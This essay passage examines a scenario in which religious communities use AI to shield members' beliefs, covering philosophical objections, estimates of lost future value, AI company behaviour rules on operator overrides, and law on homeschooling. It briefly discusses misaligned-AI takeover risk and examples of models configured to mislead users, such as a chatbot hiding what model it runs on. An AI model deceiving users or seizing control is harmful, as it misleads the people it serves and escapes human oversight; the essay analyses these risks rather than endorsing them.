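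The comparison is much weaker for the age of the Earth. Carlsmith's puzzles arise because, on the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about values for the idealised self to discover. But there is a truth about the Earth's age, and someone who would give up creationism after seeing the evidence is making an ordinary factual mistake. Correcting it might change the homeschoolers' lives a great deal if they live as they do because they think every line of the Bible is literally true. If they mainly value their families, their worship and their Wednesday meetings, they could accept the geologists' dates and carry on much as before. Shlegeris's ending is persuasive partly because he chose a belief that outsiders can confidently call false.

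Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves are advisers whom we may follow or ignore. They might still agree on some things, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats. On this view, the pastor doesn't have to obey the version of himself that would lose his faith. The children in the co-op are worse off than the pastor, because they never find out that other advisers exist.

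### Secular groups and Shlegeris himself

Shlegeris's psychological claim would apply to other groups as well as Christians. Forethought's MacAskill thinks that once people can edit their own minds, they may face social pressure to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever their community regards as racist or communist. In 2021, Wei Dai described bad reasoning by people around him on both sides of American politics. In local policy discussions, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him, including one he had trusted with much of his money, had become certain that the 2020 election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it.

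The argument also raises a question about Shlegeris's confidence in himself. He says he would find these choices challenging, but he trusts himself to work them out with his friends' help. He is much less confident in people who haven't been thinking about such issues for more than a decade. Yet he would do what the pastor does, which is to consider which ways of changing his values he is happy with and then decide how much contact to have with the rest of society.

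They would probably differ on matters of fact, since Shlegeris would presumably want to know the age of the Earth even if the answer upset him. On values, he would use his present judgement to decide what may change that judgement, and if Carlsmith is right, nobody can entirely avoid this. Ten years of practice among like-minded friends might make someone better at deciding this, or just more attached to the group's conclusions. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that people would choose different places to send a friend to become wiser, such as LessWrong or church.

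### One locked-in world or many locked-in communities

Most writing about lock-in concerns one regime or set of values prevailing everywhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a method, summarised by Forethought's MacAskill, in which a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever trains an AGI (an AI about as capable as people across the board) to understand and enforce it. The power puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in many places. It also reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted, which MacAskill compares to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Much of what Forethought published in January 2026 was also global in scope, including pieces on world government and an international project to build AGI.

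In Shlegeris's scenario, many groups each fix their own values and none of them takes over. The same method could work for them on a small scale. A church could train an AI on its statement of faith and reload the original every century to check what the current one was teaching. This would also help prevent the gradual drift that has changed many religious communities even when their members stayed. The church wouldn't need an army, as long as the surrounding state kept the peace and left it alone.

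One clear advantage of many enclaves over a single global creed is that they leave room for people with other values. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse think groups with very different values might each get most of what they want by dividing up resources. For example, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible could have all the other reachable galaxies.

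But Paul Christiano has described a drawback of letting groups live securely side by side. In 2021 he proposed that AIs compete on people's behalf, earning money and providing protection, so that people could work out what they want at their own pace. He was uneasy about this because competition is a check on bad thinking. A community with deeply dysfunctional ways of forming beliefs would normally lose out to people with more accurate beliefs. If its resources are guaranteed, the only solution may be to wait for someone to "snap out of it". A basic income and a tolerant state would give Shlegeris's homeschoolers this kind of security.

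Dai thought the problem might be worse, because people may have learned to reason as well as they do only through competition. He argued that the habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because others adopted them to avoid being conquered or to become as rich. People also use beliefs, like clothes, to signal things about themselves, so without competition their standards of reasoning could drift as randomly as fashion. Christiano saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He added that cases with a lot of backsliding often seem to depend on violence or insecure property, which his proposal was meant to prevent.

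### How much is at stake?

The same exchange includes two of the few numerical estimates of how much could be lost to this problem. Dai estimated that "easily" more than 50% of the future's potential value would be lost because people failed to deliberate well, for instance because they were persuaded by bad ideas and then had their AIs lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to hard ones. He thought the main risk among the easy failures was that people would be able to lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

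On the podcast, Greenblatt expected the future to achieve 10 to 20% of its possible value if people keep control of AI and stay basically sane, and countries about as democratic as France control the vast majority of cosmic resources. He set zero as the value of a universe run by an AI with an arbitrary goal he doesn't care about. He thought much of the loss would come from people not trying very hard to reflect, and some from disagreements that remained even after their reasoning had improved a lot. MacAskill's estimate is lower, at 5 to 10% of what the future might be worth if humanity survives, although he once put it below 1%.

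| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dai, 2021 | More than 50% lost | Losses from bad deliberation |
| Christiano, 2021 | About 20% lost | Losses from bad deliberation, half of them avoidable by the wisest people alive |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 10–20% achieved | Value left after all losses, if people stay in control, sane and broadly democratic |
| MacAskill, 2025 | 5–10% achieved | Value left after all losses, on average, if humanity survives |

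The figures in the table measure different things, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gap between Christiano and Greenblatt. If only half the loss Greenblatt expects came from poor reflection, that half would still be 40 to 45% of the possible value, at least twice Christiano's total. Each estimate also depends on whose idea of the best future it uses. Greenblatt uses the future he would choose after thinking very hard and deferring to whatever body he considered most reasonable. A pastor who did the same would probably choose a different future and get a different number.

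None of the four estimated how much would be lost to enclaves in particular, and on a cosmic scale the loss might be close to nothing. On the podcast, Shlegeris separated two hopes he used to have, that the future would achieve most of the value it could and that it wouldn't contain depressing things, even small ones. His example of a small depressing thing was people on Earth keeping their factory farms while their descendants settle the stars. Greenblatt put the badness of those farms at something like 10⁻⁴⁰ of the worst that could happen in the universe. Homeschooling enclaves would be a similarly small disappointment, unless they held a large share of votes or resources. Far more is at stake if the people who control whole galaxies are just as unwilling to reflect.

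### Why Greenblatt still puts AI takeover first

Shlegeris and Greenblatt both think human decisions matter most to how the future turns out, ahead of AI takeover. Greenblatt specifically means how the people in control decide what to do with the future. He puts misaligned AI and who holds power next, but isn't sure of their order. Shlegeris ranks acausal trade (bargains between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other) third and who holds power fourth, which seems to leave takeover second. He isn't very confident in his order either.

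Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most people should work on preventing takeover, because they can do more about it. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the chance of any catastrophe, including takeover, at about 50%. As a rough comparison, suppose a future with a takeover has no value and one without any catastrophe has about 15% of the possible value. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point then adds about 0.15 points of expected value. Raising the value of catastrophe-free futures by one point adds about 0.5, since they have about a 50% chance of happening. Work on takeover is therefore better only if reducing the risk by a point is more than about three times as easy as raising the value of those futures by a point.

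Greenblatt gave a more extreme example. An intervention that raised the value of a future without takeover from 10% to 50% would slightly increase expected value, from 9.5% to 10%, even if it also raised the risk of takeover from 5% to 80%. He called this a terrible trade in practice, and he worried that people who chose their work by such calculations would be less cooperative.

Shlegeris says Redwood has focused on takeover for the same practical reason. It has taken easy opportunities to work on the other problems, except perhaps the one both men rank first, which is helping people make better decisions about the future. In 2021 Christiano rated bad deliberation about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received 10 to 100 times less investment. He saw this as a strong initial case for more people to work on it.

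## Would AI companies, honest chatbots or governments prevent it?

Shlegeris assumed that no one would decide centrally how far AIs may help people protect their beliefs. Several LessWrong commenters thought someone would intervene. Their discussion was short, and the essay has drawn few other responses. The only comment on the EA Forum was an automatically generated summary.

### The companies' own rules

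One reader objected that no leading company would let its AI keep people ignorant of the truth. The behaviour specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which say how their models should act, arguably require objectivity. The reader also assumed, as does *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, that an AI aligned to neither of the two leading developers would not last long. On that assumption, a church couldn't get its AI elsewhere.

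Another commenter replied that OpenAI's specification mostly allows what Shlegeris describes. Community leaders who write the AI's standing instructions can stop members from getting information that conflicts with the ideology. The commenter thought that OpenAI intended to give parents that freedom and that it would be odd for a private company to decide which beliefs parents may protect.

The text mostly supports the second commenter. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. The "root" rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of operators (businesses or groups that build a service on the model, which OpenAI calls developers), and then those of users. Honesty and objectivity are user-level defaults, so an operator can switch them off with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside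 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that requiring an explicit instruction makes the change transparent to whoever writes it, but acknowledges that the end user may not know about it.

If a Christian curriculum company wanted a science tutor that taught a young Earth and never mentioned evolution, OpenAI's rules would readily allow the tutor to omit evolution. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app declines to discuss sports news. In another, a ninth-grade pupil tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem for him. The tutor keeps giving hints because the operator's instructions outrank the pupil's. The same ranking would apply if a pupil asked the science tutor about fossils.

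Teaching the young Earth as fact goes against the default of answering factual questions from the evidence, but the operator can override that too. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and when a user asks, the chatbot says it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, a separate set of rules for customers. Whether OpenAI allows the tutor could therefore depend on whether its staff regard young-Earth lessons as deception or as religious education.

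Some of OpenAI's firmer commitments might also apply. It promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". In October 2025 it also added a root rule, according to its *Model Release Notes*, that supports people's connection to the wider world and discourages anything that could isolate them. A strict reader could apply both to an enclave. But OpenAI illustrates the second rule with loneliness and emotional closeness to the chatbot, and a homeschooler with five siblings and a busy church isn't isolated in that sense.

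OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where it promises that customisation will never override honesty or objectivity. It reasons that people who use a restricted service can go to ChatGPT instead, but a child can't do that if their parents have blocked it. OpenAI also trusts that operators who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market, but here the customers are parents who are paying for the restrictions.

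OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update could affect how an AI tutor answers a child who asks which animals drowned in Noah's flood. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned no change to what operators may override.

Operators have less freedom under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). They can limit Claude to certain topics, but they can't have it deceive users, and Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who asked which idealised self should count, wrote significant parts.

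A tutor built on Claude could leave out evolution. It could explain what young-Earth creationists believe, since Anthropic doesn't count it as lying to answer within a framework that is clear from context. But it couldn't sincerely tell a child that the Earth is 6,000 years old. If she asked about evolution, it would have to say that it couldn't discuss the subject, so she would know there was more to find out.

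| Operator's instruction | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Leave evolution out of lessons | Permitted | Permitted, but Claude should admit that it can't discuss it |
| Explain the young Earth as the church's belief | Permitted | Permitted |
| Teach the young Earth as fact | Permitted if the instruction is explicit, though usage policies may forbid it | Forbidden, unless the religious framework is clear |
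| Tell a pupil that no scientist disagrees | The model should comply, though usage policies may forbid it | Forbidden |

An adult who opens a Christian app knows what kind of answers to expect. The hard question for Anthropic is whether the religious framework can also be clear to a seven-year-old who has never met another one and may think she is just learning science. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, but Yuval Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution's section on them is very brief and abstract. Anthropic also says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

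A community could also avoid both companies' rules by running its own model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download, run on their own machines and customise. A church could retrain one on its statement of faith. It wouldn't need the world's best AI to teach inaccurate biology, but it might need something close to the best to protect its members from the most persuasive outside AIs. The first reader's assumption that only the leading companies matter is therefore more plausible for protection against outside persuasion than for teaching.

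Even the commenter who defended Shlegeris's reading of the rules expected the rules to improve. If companies can make AIs reliably follow a document like OpenAI's, the commenter would be somewhat surprised if companies and governments couldn't write one that avoided the problem. They may be able to write such a document, but they would first have to agree that there is a problem.

### What religious users can already buy

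Existing products for religious users do some of what the pastor in Shlegeris's story needs. Magisterium AI, a chatbot that the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions from Catholic documents and cites them. Text With Jesus, an app from the same year, lets people chat with an AI that plays Jesus or one of his disciples. These products shape what their own chatbots say, but they don't stop anyone from using a different one. A chatbot can also be faithful to a religion without teaching creationism. The Catholic Church accepts that evolution can be compatible with the faith, so a chatbot that followed its teaching would tell a child the same.

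Other products already restrict what people look at. Covenant Eyes, which is popular with American evangelicals, takes screenshots, uses AI to check them for pornography and reports what it finds to someone the user has chosen. Many Haredim in Israel carry "kosher" phones, which have no internet access and need a rabbinical committee's approval. These tools block a whole medium or look for one kind of image. They don't distinguish a geology lesson that supports the faith from one that undermines it, although a modern language model could. Someone who wanted a sealed system would mostly need to combine existing technologies.

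### Meeting an honest chatbot

Another LessWrong commenter thought most people in such communities would eventually talk to an honest chatbot, out of curiosity or by chance. The commenter reasoned that in a future that had avoided the other disasters, anyone should be free to use an AI that cared about their welfare, and nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its user from ever talking to an honest one. If the honest chatbot thought someone was in a bad situation, it would change their mind, perhaps by first persuading them to keep talking to it. The commenter wasn't very confident, and said the outcome depended on how thoroughly a community could legally prevent such contact.

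According to one reply, if people knew that one chatbot would end their faith and another wouldn't, they would probably choose the second, and somebody would probably sell it to them. According to another, talking to an honest chatbot is structurally no different from talking to a dishonest one that would take all your money. Both are strangers with something to say, so people could reasonably have their own AI monitor any conversation that they or their children had with another AI.

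An honest chatbot may have trouble getting through, because it would behave much like a predator. If an unfamiliar AI tells a teenager that her family is hiding things from her and asks her to stay in touch, a good filter should detect it. Her parents would want it blocked even if they had no interest in protecting a doctrine. Dai and Christiano's argument about filters suggests that even people who want to let honest arguments in may find it difficult to tell an honest chatbot from a predator.

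This objection also conflicts with the one about company rules, because a chatbot that set out to deconvert users would be breaking those rules. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. They may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but they shouldn't try to persuade the user to give it up. If a homeschooler asked ChatGPT how old the Earth is, it should tell him without arguing further. A plain answer might still be enough to persuade someone who already had doubts. But in the experiments that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the researchers had told the AI to argue against them.

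Even rare conversations with honest chatbots could shrink an enclave over time. If one member in a hundred had an unscreened conversation with one each year, and one in ten of those people left, the enclave would lose 0.1% of its members a year. At that rate, leaving aside births and deaths, it would still exist after 1,000 years but would have lost most of its members.

### Would governments step in?

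The commenter who trusted in honest chatbots also expected society to have some rule against forcing people to use only AIs that tell egregious falsehoods and hide the truth. Shlegeris replied to objections of this kind that AIs could conceivably be designed to enforce an official policy on how people should reflect and change their minds, but that this seemed illiberal. He thought that if America handled this the way it handles similar questions, it would straightforwardly leave people alone, and he asked whether the commenter was surprised that America lets parents homeschool. The commenter wasn't, but would be surprised if AI enclaves became common enough to fracture society.

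So the disagreement is smaller than it first seemed. If enclaves survive but stay rare, Shlegeris would still regret that they exist, but his worry about a permanent voting bloc would mostly no longer apply.

Governments already differ in how much control they give parents over their children's education. Homeschooling is legal in every American state, and some states don't require parents to notify anyone. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Germany requires children to attend school, with rare exceptions. When a Christian family challenged this, the German Constitutional Court ruled against them in 2003, partly because it thought the public had a legitimate interest in preventing religious "parallel societies". The European Court of Human Rights accepted that reasoning in 2006. In 2019, it found that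 Germany hadn't violated a homeschooling family's rights by taking four children from their parents for about three weeks.

A rich democracy can therefore restrict this kind of isolation and remain a democracy, which weakens Shlegeris's appeal to American practice. But school attendance wouldn't necessarily open up an enclave with good AI. The European Court pointed out that the parents could still educate their children after school and at weekends. A church's AI could use that time to prepare a child for everything the biology teacher would say. The German rule does still ensure that children have regular contact with teachers and classmates whom the church didn't choose.

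A government could apply the same idea to AI by requiring that every child sometimes talk to a person or system that the elders don't control. One online commenter, writing about religious enclaves rather than AI, suggested a compulsory week each year in which children learn about the outside world, meet people who live differently and can choose to leave, with support, but doubted that parents who wanted an enclave would ever agree. With AI, the state would also have to stop parents from undoing the effect in the other 51 weeks, which would mean monitoring what families' AIs say at home.

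### Would prevention be right?

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives one of the best-known arguments for leaving such communities alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that people differ too much for any one kind of society to be best for everyone. His utopia is a framework in which people can form whatever communities they like, join any that will accept them and leave when they wish. A community may be strict, religious and illiberal inside, as long as it doesn't force anyone to belong. On this view, a government shouldn't stop a pastor and other adults from choosing filters for themselves.

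Nozick saw that children complicate this. He thought they must somehow learn what alternatives the world offers, but recognised that their community might want to keep that knowledge from them. He didn't resolve the conflict. The right to leave does little for someone who has never heard of anywhere else to go, so even Nozick's framework gives weak support to an enclave that tells its children nothing about the outside.

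Joel Feinberg, another philosopher, puts the child's side more strongly in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), arguing that children have some rights "in trust". A child can't yet use her right to choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate it in advance by removing the choice before she grows up. People who apply this to the Amish usually worry that only eight years of schooling closes off most professions. AI would remove much of that worry. A child in Shlegeris's enclave might learn university-level calculus and have a guaranteed income, so she could live almost anywhere. The remaining objection would be that she had never heard a serious case against her parents' beliefs.

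That objection is harder to turn into law, because every upbringing makes some lives less likely. Secular parents, for example, rarely give their children a fair chance of becoming Hasidic. But a state could ask for much less than a neutral upbringing. It could require only that people know by adulthood that other ways of life exist, that they have money in their own name, and that they can consult an AI their parents didn't choose. Most of today's homeschooling families already meet the first condition, but Shlegeris's completely sealed co-op would not. Such a law would not require the co-op's members to reach any particular conclusion.

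The restrictions on binding commitments that Christiano favoured in 2021 would apply to adults too, and he called them "paternalistic". He thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of the danger that people would lock in a poor view.

He didn't list the commitments he would restrict. Plausible examples are a church that instructs its AI to reject every future request to loosen the filters, even from the elders who installed them, and a believer who has his own mind altered so that no evidence can change it. A ban on these would let people isolate themselves but keep them free to stop later. Such a ban is easier to defend than a rule about how people should reflect, although a government might struggle to detect a commitment that a church had built into an AI on its own computers.

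It also wouldn't cover the most ordinary version of Shlegeris's scenario, in which a congregation votes every January to keep its filters. That congregation would never have bound itself to anything, and it could keep voting the same way for a thousand years. Its children would live behind the filters without a vote, so protecting them would require something closer to Feinberg's right or the German school rule.
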